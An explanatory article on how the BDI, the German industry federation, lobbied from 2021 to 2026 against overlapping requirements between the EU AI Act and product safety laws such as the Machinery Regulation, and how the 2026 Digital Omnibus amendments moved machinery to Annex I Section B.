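# The German industry federation BDI and double regulation under the EU AI Act

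## What is double regulation, and which rules apply to AI in an industrial product?

The BDI, German industry's main federation, uses the term "double regulation" for cases where two European Union laws impose overlapping requirements, documentation and assessment duties on the same product. A manufacturer who builds artificial intelligence (AI) into a machine, a medical device or a radio must obey the safety law for that class of product. Since 2024 there has also been a European Union law on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. The BDI has argued since 2021 that the product laws alone should govern AI in such products.

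The Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie (BDI) is the umbrella organisation of German industry and industry-related service firms. Its *Our mission Statement* (2023) puts its size at 39 industry associations, more than 100,000 companies with around eight million employees, and 15 representations in the German federal states. The BDI lobbies in Brussels and Berlin and is listed in the EU Transparency Register (1771817758-48) and the German Lobbyregister (R000534). In its position paper *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives both numbers, Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) complain of "fragmented obligations, unclear conformity assessment pathways and overlapping requirements".

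### How EU product law works

Most EU safety law for industrial goods follows a common model, the New Legislative Framework (NLF), which the EU set out in a 2008 decision. Under it, lawmakers state what a product must achieve and leave the engineering detail to technical standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, is one example. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date that a July 2023 corrigendum changed from 14 January.

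A machine builder starts from the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of that regulation, which are binding but general. For example, a protective device must keep people from reaching parts that are in motion, but the text specifies no distances or reaction times. The builder carries out a risk assessment to find out which requirements apply, then eliminates the hazards by design or, where that is impossible, reduces the risk.

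The numbers come from harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a machine built to that standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who chooses another solution must show in the technical file that it meets the legal requirement, which is usually more work.

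The next step is the conformity assessment, in which the maker shows that the product meets the law. The 2008 decision sets out several procedures for this, called modules and lettered A to H. Under module A the maker checks its own design and production without outside involvement. Under module B a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, examines the design. Under module G the notified body verifies the individual unit, and under module H it assesses the maker's whole quality system. Module A is enough for any machine outside the special categories in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation.

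The maker then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product's compliance, and adds the CE mark. It keeps the technical file for at least ten years in case an authority asks for it. The CE mark is therefore the maker's own statement that the product complies, even when a notified body was involved. Public authorities do most of their checks after the product is on sale.

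The AI Act follows the same model, with its own requirements, harmonised standards, notified bodies, declaration and CE mark. The two laws can therefore overlap in both procedure and content.

### When AI in a product is high-risk

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements short of a ban to high-risk AI systems, which it defines in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, whatever equipment the software runs on. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have their own safety law. In a factory, a program that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour falls under Article 6(2), while a camera system that guards a press falls under Article 6(1).

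Article 6(1) sets two conditions that must both be met. First, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or must itself be such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, which involves an outside body.

The 2024 wording defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Under the second condition, a part can qualify even if its purpose is not safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency, which is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A program that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome of its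 failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

The condition on outside assessment looks simpler but has caused more trouble. Several product laws let a maker avoid the notified body if it applies harmonised standards in full, which raises the question of whether an outside assessment is still "required". In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission says it is, because the maker may choose the procedure but that choice does not affect the risk class. Article 43(3) of the AI Act supports this reading. It contains a rule for makers of high-risk systems who opt out of third-party assessment, and that rule would have no purpose if opting out removed the high-risk label. However, the guidelines are still a draft, and their general part states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

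For a system that meets both conditions, the main duties are these:

- Article 9: a risk management system
- Article 10: quality rules for training, validation and test data
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: automatic logs
- Article 13: information and instructions for the user
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- Article 17: a quality management system in the company that supplies the AI

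### Sections A and B of Annex I

Whether these duties apply directly to a manufacturer depends on which section of Annex I lists its product law. In the 2024 text, Section A lists twelve NLF laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. For products covered by these laws, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law.

Section B lists laws on cars, tractors, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, most of which rely on official type approval. An AI system in a car can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), but almost nothing else in the AI Act then applies to it. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 amend the transport laws so that the Commission must take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account when it adopts detailed rules under those laws on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore has no AI duties of this kind until the Commission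 adds them to vehicle law. The Commission does not have to take Article 17, on quality management, into account.

Under Section A, the maker must comply with two laws, with duties that apply from a fixed date. Under Section B, it must comply with only one, and the AI requirements in that law depend on later legislation.

### A robot that stops for people

One example is an industrial robot arm that shares its workspace with people. Cameras monitor the area, and a machine-learning system stops the arm when it detects a person too close. The robot's manufacturer built in the system, which continues to learn in use. The rules described below are those of the 2024 text; the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

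The vision system is a safety component. The European Commission's machinery example is nearly the same case, a computer vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The system also meets the condition on outside assessment, because Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation covers machinery with embedded systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A notified body must take part in assessing such machinery, but only for the learning system, not the whole robot. The vision system is therefore high-risk, and because machinery was listed in Section A, both laws apply in full.

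The result is less certain if the manufacturer trains the system once and then freezes it. A recital of the Machinery Regulation excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" from the special procedure, but it is debatable whether a frozen neural network fits that description. If it does, a detector sold separately falls under Part B of the same annex, which covers protective devices that detect people. The supplier may then do the assessment itself, provided it follows harmonised standards throughout, but in the Commission's view the system remains high-risk. If the robot maker instead builds in a frozen detector that is not sold separately, neither part of the annex clearly covers it. Module A would then suffice and the AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not apply, so two robots that do the same thing could end up in different legal classes.

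The Machinery Regulation already sets many AI rules for the robot that goes on learning. The risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the arm within its defined task and movement space, and must block any change to its settings during learning that could create a hazard. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. Where relevant, the robot must communicate its planned actions to operators in a form they can understand. If part of the protective device fails, the arm must stop or must not start. Where appropriate, the technical file must describe the system's capabilities, limits and data, and how the maker developed, tested and validated it. Authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance.

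The table sets these rules against the AI Act's duties.

| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act (2024 text) | Overlapping or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Assessment before sale, including foreseeable changes in behaviour | Article 9: continuous process over the system's life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights | Overlap on safety; fundamental rights and continuous review are new |
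| Data | Description in the technical file, where appropriate | Article 10: data must be relevant and sufficiently representative; maker must examine it for bias | Mostly new |
| Documentation | Technical file, kept for ten years | Article 11: technical file with detail on the AI system | Overlap in form; some content is new |
| Logs | Safety-related decision data kept for one year; record of interventions and safety software versions for five years after upload | Article 12: automatic recording of events over the system's life | Overlap, with different specifications |
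| Information for users | Instructions for use and warnings of remaining risks | Article 13: also accuracy, known limits and oversight measures | Overlap; the AI detail is new |
| Human control | Emergency stop, correction at all times, comprehensible signals | Article 14: people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Large overlap; guarding against over-reliance on the system is new |
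| Reliability and security | Control system must withstand faults and foreseeable malicious attacks | Article 15: also declared accuracy levels and defences against manipulated training data | Overlap; the AI-specific parts are new |
| Quality management | Procedures for series production; a full quality system only under module H | Article 17: documented quality management system in every case | New, unless the maker has chosen module H |

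Some of the rows marked as new also relate to machine safety. A detector trained on few images of people kneeling or wearing unusual work clothes may fail to stop the arm for them. The data rules in Article 10 address the cause of that failure, and the Machinery Regulation's rule that nobody may reach the moving arm addresses its result. Whether this counts as double regulation depends on whether the cause and the result are treated as one subject or two.

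A single assessment covers both lists. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure of the product law, and the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 become part of it. For the learning robot, this means one of the Machinery Regulation's procedures with a notified body. A body that already assesses machinery may also check the AI requirements once the authorities have confirmed that it meets the AI Act's conditions on independence and competence. It also gains new powers to inspect the training and test data where necessary and, as a last resort, the trained model itself.

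Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires a single technical file covering both the Act and the Machinery Regulation, and the Machinery Regulation requires a single declaration of conformity. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets the maker include the AI tests and reports in its existing procedures. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) allow the same for risk management and quality management where the product law already requires them.

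Under the Machinery Regulation, the supplier of the separately sold detector could assess it without a notified body by following the machinery standards. Article 43(3) allows this only if the supplier has also followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the AI requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

Industry's own descriptions of the overlap differ on whether one product needs two conformity assessments. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*, a question-and-answer document from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, refers in one place to two separate assessments. Elsewhere it acknowledges that Articles 8(2) and 43(3) allow the AI requirements to be included in the existing procedure, and objects instead that these requirements still apply on top of comparable duties in the product law. The second description fits the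 2024 text better. Article 43(3) combines the assessments but removes none of the requirements, so where both laws regulate the robot's logs, its maker has to satisfy both.

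## What has the BDI asked for since 2021, and why?

In 2021 the BDI complained that the draft AI Act classed too many industrial uses as high-risk. By spring 2026 it wanted the Act to exclude AI in machinery altogether. Its reasoning changed less. The BDI has long held that the risk of an AI system depends on how it is used, and since 2023 it has argued that a second law on the same subject mostly adds cost.

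### 2021: too broad a category

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In an article from the same year, *EU rules for artificial intelligence*, the BDI welcomed the plan to match duties to risk. It thought that an approach based on European values could even give European companies a competitive advantage. But it objected to the definition of high-risk applications, which it said would also cover less risky industrial ones. It argued that the full set of high-risk duties would then deter smaller firms, especially start-ups, from developing these industrial applications.

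The article names no application that the draft would wrongly cover. Its examples of AI in industry, such as finding faults in production or sorting customer e-mails, are meant to show companies how simple AI can be. It does not mention product safety law.

The BDI followed with detailed comments on 8 November 2021. In its summary of them, *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it saw "considerable need for improvement in many areas" of the draft. It was more positive about the draft report by the European Parliament's two lead committees. In its *Comments on the IMCO-LIBE Draft Report on the European AI Act*, it welcomed many of the amendments but still wanted significant changes.

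### July 2023: nine demands with the employers

By mid-2023 Parliament and the Council of member states had each adopted a position, and both were negotiating the final text with the Commission. For these talks the BDI issued a joint paper with the BDA, the confederation of German employers' associations. Both federations put their names to it. In *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), they made nine core demands:

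1. Definitions: only systems that go on learning by themselves should count as AI. Systems long established in industry, for instance in robotics, should not.
2. High-risk systems: the context and type of use should decide the class.
3. Transition periods: companies should have 36 months to comply instead of 24, and perhaps 48 for high-risk AI in products.
4. Standards: the standards bodies should work faster without losing quality, and their AI standards should not contradict one another.
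5. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under official supervision: small firms should be able to join with little paperwork.
6. Foundation models: the law should not impose strict requirements without regard to the risk of the eventual use.
7. Implementation: Germany should settle early which authority does what, and sector-specific guidance should keep up with the technology without new legislation each time.
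8. Liability: the EU should finish the AI Act before it negotiates liability rules for AI.
9. Work: the existing rights of works councils should govern AI in the workplace, with no need for each affected employee to consent.

The second demand is closest to the later dispute. The two federations called a blanket approach to high-risk uses inappropriate, including for AI in products under Annex II of the drafts, which later became Annex I. They also wanted further exemptions for particular sectors, such as transport and medical devices.

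They also asked that makers certify their own high-risk systems. They argued that compulsory outside assessment costs money, delays innovation and hardly reduces risk, and that it could cause a backlog if notified bodies were slow to build up expertise. This would have changed less for AI in products than it seems to, because such AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if product law already requires outside assessment, and the federations would have kept that assessment for especially risky applications in particular sectors.

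The narrow definition of AI could have mattered more. Under it, the robot whose vision system keeps learning would fall under the AI Act, but the same robot with a frozen detector would not, whatever its risk class. The BDI has kept to this idea. In February 2026, Khubbeeva and Pühl proposed making "adaptivity" an essential characteristic of AI, to separate it from static software that product law already governs. But their wording is looser and includes systems that adjust their parameters or their behaviour in response to new input. This could also cover a frozen detector, which stops the arm in response to a new image.

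### September 2023: a narrower test for AI in products

Two months later the BDI went through the draft article by article in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (Khubbeeva, 2023), stating for most articles which of the three institutions' versions it preferred. In July it had warned of overlaps with other digital laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and the Data Act. In September it added sectoral safety rules to the list.

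For AI in products, the BDI proposed a narrower definition of high-risk than the one in the later Act. AI would be high-risk only if it directly influenced the safety-relevant elements that make an outside assessment of the product necessary. The learning vision system would still be high-risk, because it is the reason the robot needs a notified body. A second AI program that predicts when a gearbox in the same robot will wear out would not be high-risk, even if a wrong forecast could lead to a dangerous breakdown.

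Khubbeeva also asked that industries that are already tightly regulated, such as medical devices and aviation, get "sectorial treatment" under their own laws, which is closer to the BDI's present position. The BDI strongly objected to Parliament's version of Article 8, on compliance, because it feared the article would interfere with existing product law and create more overlaps with the New Legislative Framework.

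The BDI showed the same preference for one law per subject on smaller points. Parliament wanted high-risk systems to record their energy consumption, and the BDI replied that only environmental law should deal with energy use. It saw no added value in a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, since Parliament's version of the risk management system already covered those rights.

The BDI also objected that a strict duty of human oversight could amount to a ban on fully autonomous uses. Some automated factory processes are too fast for a person to supervise directly, and in some, human intervention would itself be dangerous. The BDI accepted Parliament's wording because it adapted oversight to the context and the level of automation.

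On timing, the paper called 36 months "the absolute minimum" for companies and authorities alike.

The paper covers only part of what the BDI wanted in 2023. Khubbeeva assumed that only points already raised by one of the three institutions could still enter the law, and left out other changes the BDI would have liked. This may be why the paper does not call for taking all industrial products out of the Act.

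### Foundation models and the intended purpose

Parliament had also proposed duties for the providers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies adapt to many tasks. The BDI responded with its case for use-based regulation, arguing that a model without a specific purpose has no specific risk to assess, so regulating the model itself would contradict the Act's risk-based approach. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* would place the duties on whoever determines the intended purpose of an AI system.

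The BDI argues that a model can have an almost unlimited number of applications, so its developer often cannot know the risks of each one, let alone reduce them. A manufacturer that builds a language model into a machine's controls, however, knows what the machine does and who stands near it. The July paper with the BDA had also argued that it makes no economic sense to demand high predictability and interpretability from every model when only a few applications need them. The BDI also wants developers to be able to rule out certain risky uses.

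This principle burdens some of the BDI's own members, because a machine builder who sets the purpose also takes on the duties. The BDI therefore wanted the model's developer to pass on a limited amount of information so that companies further down the chain could meet their duties, such as explainability requirements. It also asked to extend protection against unfair contract terms to larger companies, because Parliament had intended it for small firms and start-ups.

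In July, the two federations wanted a discussion of whether model developers could feasibly disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. In September, the BDI went further and urged lawmakers to delete the duty to disclose them.

By 2025 the AI Act was in force, with duties for general-purpose models, and the BDI's concern had shifted to the companies that build on those models. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (2025), it warned against an "inappropriate shifting of responsibilities" from model providers to the companies that fine-tune or use their models, and it expected many European companies to fine-tune models. This is compatible with its 2023 position if developers keep the duties that concern the model itself and whoever sets the purpose takes on those that concern its use. But the earlier papers mainly defended model developers against duties they could not fulfil,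 while the 2025 paper mainly defends their customers. The BDI also called the Act's thresholds for models with "systemic risk" arbitrary, because they are based on quantities such as computing power rather than actual risk.

### July 2025: out of the Act, or into Section B

*Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, dated 15 July 2025, was the BDI's contribution to a package of simpler digital rules that the Commission had announced. It contains two different demands about AI in products.

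In the summary, the BDI asks the EU to exclude Annex I. The introduction to the AI chapter explains that products already covered by European product regulation should be removed from the scope of the AI Act, and any rules that prove necessary should be added to the product laws. The detailed proposal a page later is more cautious. It would merge Sections A and B of Annex I and apply the Section B approach to all of it, so that AI requirements are added to each product law step by step.

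With an exclusion, the robot maker would be subject only to the current Machinery Regulation until lawmakers saw a need for more rules, whereas a merger would still lead to rules modelled on the AI Act, as part of machinery law.

Either version departs from the reasoning of 2023, when the BDI and the BDA rejected blanket classification and wanted AI, including AI in products, to be classified by its use. Excluding every product in Annex I is itself a blanket rule, because it sorts AI by the law that covers the product. The BDI would presumably reply that product law already takes the intended use into account.

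The paper gives several reasons:

- The harmonised standards for AI were late, and manufacturers could not tell whether they would fit or contradict the standards that already govern their products.
- Bodies that assess products under the existing laws had neither clear authority nor the means to check AI requirements, and in sectors such as medical devices they were already under strain.
- Products in Annex I pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights of all systems under the Act, yet face some of its most extensive duties.

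The BDI also thought that authorities were applying the high-risk class too broadly. It complained that, in discussions on radio equipment and toys, some authorities had treated AI for cybersecurity as a safety component and had treated outside assessment as mandatory even where the manufacturer may do its own. In its later draft guidelines, the Commission takes the same view of outside assessment as those authorities.

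The BDI wanted Section B's approach for all products, yet it described the risk of double regulation as particularly pressing for cars, which are already in Section B. In the BDI's view, EU type approval and the technical regulations of the UNECE, the United Nations commission in which countries agree on common vehicle rules, already cover all relevant aspects of high-risk AI in cars. Adding the AI Act's requirements to type approval would duplicate documents and audits, and differences between EU and UNECE rules could create new trade barriers. If the BDI is right, moving other products to Section B would only postpone the duplication for them.

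The BDI's condition for the merger was that sectoral rules must not go beyond the AI Act. This would stop authorities from adding duties, but it would not help the carmaker, whose complaint is about the AI Act's own requirements.

### The same argument in other fields

The BDI has also objected to additional laws outside product safety. In *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (2024), its position on the proposed AI liability directive, it pointed to the extensive new rules in the AI Act and argued against unnecessary new regulation. By July 2025 it wanted the EU to stop work on the directive at once and address any proven gap through laws such as the AI Act or the Product Liability Directive.

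In its paper *Digital Fitness Check* of 10 March 2026, the BDI (2026) opposed new legislation on AI at work, arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive already provided comprehensive rules. The BDI treats the AI Act as a superfluous second law for machinery, but for employment and liability it counts the Act among the existing laws that make another one unnecessary.

### February 2026: the demands on the Digital Omnibus

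The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The BDI answered with the paper of 23 February 2026. According to the German Lobbyregister's entry *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)* (2026), the BDI sent the paper the same day to members of the Bundestag and to the federal ministries for labour, digital affairs and the economy.

Khubbeeva and Pühl dropped the request for an exclusion and asked instead for Sections A and B to be merged on Section B's "more flexible" logic. They also made the condition about sectoral rules more prominent. They wanted the AI Act to be a "maximum-harmonisation instrument", meaning that no delegated act, implementing act or technical specification for a single sector may require more than the Act does. Their reason was that a company selling into several sectors should not face several definitions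 of the state of the art.

The condition would also prevent the Commission from using sectoral law to set stricter rules than the AI Act, even if it found that a product needed them. For example, it could not use a measure under machinery law to add a stricter rule on training data for robots working beside people. The case for the sectoral route is that product law suits the product better, but the BDI wanted it to lead only to equal or lighter duties.

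The BDI's second large demand was for more time. The Commission had proposed to delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months for the uses in Annex III and up to 12 months for products in Section A. The BDI wanted 24 months for both, and the same delay for fines. It argued that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, and that even one typically takes at least 12 months to implement. The Commission's proposal could leave only six months between the completion of the standards and the start of the Annex III duties.

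The paper gives no source for these figures. Since companies can work on several standards at once, the figures support a gap of at least a year between finished standards and binding duties. The paper instead asks for a delay of 24 months from the old dates, which the figures do not justify.

The AI Act had given makers of AI in products 36 months to comply, counted from its entry into force in August 2024. Another 24 months would have given them five years, until August 2029. In 2023 the BDI had called three years the minimum, and together with the BDA it had suggested four as a possibility for such products.

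The BDI also changed its position on how the start date should be set. In July 2025 it wanted transition periods tied to the availability of standards. The Commission then proposed a similar arrangement, with a final deadline and an earlier start if it decided that the standards were ready. Khubbeeva and Pühl rejected this as a new source of uncertainty and asked for a fixed date. They also wanted the EU to adopt the delay quickly, separately from the rest of the package, because the first high-risk duties were due in August 2026.

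The third concern was notified bodies. Those for cars, machinery and medical devices were "already operating at capacity", according to the paper, which again gave no figures. The BDI proposed that a body already designated under a product law should undergo only a "gap assessment", a check of what it still lacks for AI, instead of a full new procedure. It opposed detailed codes for different AI technologies, arguing that unclear boundaries between them would create more work for everyone involved.

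The BDI also wanted the binding text to include an exemption for models already on sale. A recital of the proposal explained that if one unit of a model reaches the market before the high-risk duties apply, later units of the same type are also exempt until a substantial modification. In industries that build one model for many years, this could keep a product line outside the high-risk duties long after they begin.

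The March paper repeated the demands on Annex I and the 24 months almost word for word.

### The final talks and after

While the Commission, Parliament and Council were negotiating the final text, the BDI again asked for an exclusion, this time only for machinery. In a press release, its deputy director general, Holger Lösch, demanded that the AI Act not cover applications that machinery law already regulates. He attributed the overlap to a misunderstanding, saying that lawmakers too often treated industrial AI like a generic consumer application. He argued that AI in machines and robots belonged in the existing safety framework, without a second set of testing and documentation requirements. The demand was narrower than that of July 2025, which covered every product in Annex I, but for machinery it went further than the merger in the February paper.

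The three institutions reached agreement on 7 May 2026. In *AI Act Omnibus*, an article on the result, the BDI welcomed the change for machinery and the later dates of December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. It wrote that AI under the Machinery Regulation would "no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". This wording is loose, because a move to Section B changes the duties more than the classification. The BDI attributed other adjustments, including clarifications of the high-risk definition, to input from industry.

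The BDI was not satisfied, because it thought companies in many sectors still faced overlapping requirements and the actual relief would depend on how the authorities specified and applied the new rules. It promised to stay involved in that work and named the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of EU digital law, as another chance to remove burdens. On 24 November 2026, four months after the amending regulation took effect, Rhein-Zeitung's *Industrie drängt auf Tempo bei Reformen* (2026) reported that the BDI was calling for faster reforms as AI became more central to industry.

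## How far did the law move towards the BDI, and how much was its doing?

The AI Act of 2024 put AI in machinery under two laws, and the amending regulation of July 2026 put it back under one. This was the BDI's largest gain, but it covers only one of the twelve product laws for which the BDI wanted the change. Other trade associations and the German government had also pressed for relief.

### What the 2024 Act gave the BDI

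The final Act kept machinery in Section A of Annex I. Its test for AI in products also stayed broad. Article 6(1) does not contain the narrower definition the BDI proposed in September 2023.

The 36 months for makers of AI in products matched the BDI's stated minimum. For the uses in Annex III, companies got only 24.

The Act departed furthest from the BDI's principles in its rules on general-purpose models. Developers of these models have duties regardless of how their customers use them. They must, for example, publish a summary of the training content, a duty the BDI had urged lawmakers to delete. The text came closer to the BDI's position on smaller points. Article 14 adapts human oversight to the context and the system's autonomy, and Article 12 does not require companies to log energy consumption.

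The matches are weak evidence of the BDI's influence. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* supported only options that were already under discussion, so each one that reached the law already had a backer in Brussels. The 36 months, for example, came from the Council's draft.

### From the Commission's proposal to the Official Journal

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, did not change the two sections of Annex I and promised guidelines on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together. Its main change was to when the high-risk duties would start. For Annex III systems, they would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For Annex I systems, they would start twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

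In July 2025 the BDI had already asked for the sections to be merged. The *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, written for a consultation that closed on 14 October, made the same request, along with one for a delay of at least 24 months. The Commission took up neither. Its estimate that the package would save €297 million to €433 million therefore does not include any savings from the later change on machinery.

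Soon afterwards the Commission set a precedent by proposing, in a separate revision of medical device law, to move those devices to Section B. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the European association of the digital industry, called the move confirmation of what industry had long argued and asked the EU to extend it to comparable laws.

Most member states were more cautious. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 governments from late February. Finland saw advantages in a proposal by Orgalim, the European association of technology industries, to move all of Section A to Section B, but thought such a shift away from horizontal regulation needed discussion.

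Germany instead asked for a *lex specialis* rule, under which the more specific law takes precedence. A maker that complied with provisions in a Section A product law would count as meeting any AI Act requirement with the same objective. Germany also wanted to exempt machinery makers that had passed the full quality assurance procedure from most of the AI Act's quality management duties. Spain supported the *lex specialis* rule if the product law was at least as detailed as the AI Act.

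Parliament's amendments, adopted on 26 March 2026, went much further. Parliament wanted the full merger, which DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) describes as deleting Section A and placing its product categories in Section B. The *Q&A* acknowledges "significant opposition" from certifiers, trade unions, civil society groups and parts of the Commission. Parliament also wanted to narrow the definition of a safety component. The Council had no equivalent provision, according to a law-firm comparison on Mondaq.

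On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI and were heading for open conflict with Parliament. Talks that began on 28 April broke off after twelve hours, although both sides had already agreed on the new dates, according to *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026), published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that when the two sides met again, they negotiated over industrial AI into the early morning of 7 May. Annex I was therefore very probably the main obstacle. The delay was risky because the original date for the Annex III duties would have applied if no new law had been in force by 2 August 2026.

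The deal combined the two positions. During the talks the Council presidency had offered a compromise with five elements, which VDMA, the association of German machinery builders, listed in an undated position paper:

- a mechanism to limit the AI Act where product law has similar requirements
- a deadline for guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures
- a narrower definition of a safety component
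- a clarification that risk management need not cover risks which the AI does not affect
- confirmation that manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure

All but the clarification on risk management appear in the final regulation. Parliament succeeded in moving the machinery law to Section B, but the other eleven laws, including those on medical devices, stayed in Section A.

The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), promised "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety". The Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

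### What changes for the robot maker

The EU's amending regulation keeps the high-risk classification for AI in machinery, but under the new Article 2(2) only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply to such AI, mainly the classification rule itself and a rule on testing in real-world conditions.

In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must ensure a "level of protection consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, which they can extend by another two.

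This is stricter than the arrangement for cars or aircraft, which sets no deadline for the Commission. The BDI had asked for Section B because of its flexibility, but the version machinery got is much less flexible.

The maker of the robot that stops when a person comes too close must comply with the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's own high-risk duties would also have applied from August 2027, but they no longer will. A notified body must still assess the learning vision system, because the amending regulation does not change the Machinery Regulation's list of special categories. However, that body no longer needs powers under the AI Act, and the maker has one law to follow for both the robot and its vision system.

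The delegated acts should bring back much of the AI Act's content by August 2028. Rules on training data and a documented quality management system were mostly new to machinery law, and both are on the Commission's list. Machine builders will avoid a second law, but probably not its requirements. How much work this saves them depends on how closely the Commission fits those requirements to the procedures they already use.

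Standards are a further uncertainty. Until there are machinery standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards also gets the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation, but those standards are also late. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

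The regulation does not settle whether the robot with a frozen detector is high-risk. The program that assigns tasks to factory workers stays fully under the AI Act, because the move affects only AI classified as high-risk under Article 6(1).

### Smaller relief for other products

Makers of medical devices, lifts, toys and radio equipment must still comply with both the AI Act and the law for their product. However, the AI Act's new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the product law provides equivalent or higher protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall.

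Under Article 2(13), manufacturers have to wait for the Commission to confirm that a rule in their sector's law is comparable. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that name the AI systems, the duties and the conditions. Germany's proposal would have let a medical device maker rely directly on a comparable rule in medical device law.

The regulation also changes the definition of a safety component. A part now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control does not qualify. However, under the new Article 6(1b), any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

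This may change little. For example, the program that predicts gearbox wear remains a safety component if a wrong forecast could cause a dangerous breakdown, even though its maker sells it as a maintenance aid. The 2024 wording led to the same result.

Radio equipment gets a clearer exemption. If a product needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio signals, its AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

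### Demands and outcomes

The table compares the main demands that the BDI (2026) made in its February paper with the published regulation.

| BDI demand | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Merge Sections A and B of Annex I | Only machinery moves to Section B | Partly granted |
| No sectoral rule may go beyond the AI Act | Machinery rules must offer "consistent" protection; the text sets no upper limit | Not granted |
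| 24 more months for all high-risk duties | 16 months for Annex III, 12 for Annex I | Partly granted |
| Fixed start dates | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Granted |
| A separate, faster law for the delay | One package for everything | Not granted |
| No technology-based codes for notified bodies | Annex XIV keeps them | Not granted |
| A "gap assessment" for bodies already designated under product law | Existing certificates can speed up designation; a single application is available only where the product law provides for one | Partly granted |
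| 12 months' grace for marking AI output, for new systems too | Four months, only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Mostly refused |
| Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment | Article 27 stays; the assessment may refer to an existing data protection assessment | Refused, but simplified |
| Make adaptivity part of the definition of AI | Definition unchanged | Not granted |
| Put the exemption for models already on sale into the binding text | The rule that it covers a whole model stays in a recital | Not granted |

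The BDI gained less from the delay than it might seem, because the new dates are the same as the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. It gained only the certainty that the duties would not start earlier. For the marking of AI output, the final text gives less extra time than the six months the Commission originally proposed. Poland called the issue a red line, and Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also opposed the extra time.

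The impact assessment matters less to machine builders than the BDI's paper suggests. Article 27 requires it only from certain deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, and only for uses in Annex III, so the robot's manufacturer never had to carry one out. The BDI incorrectly wrote that the article binds providers of high-risk AI.

### How much can be credited to the BDI?

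The BDI got part of what it wanted on machinery, but nothing in the record shows that the BDI in particular brought this about. Even its own article on the deal credited industry as a whole.

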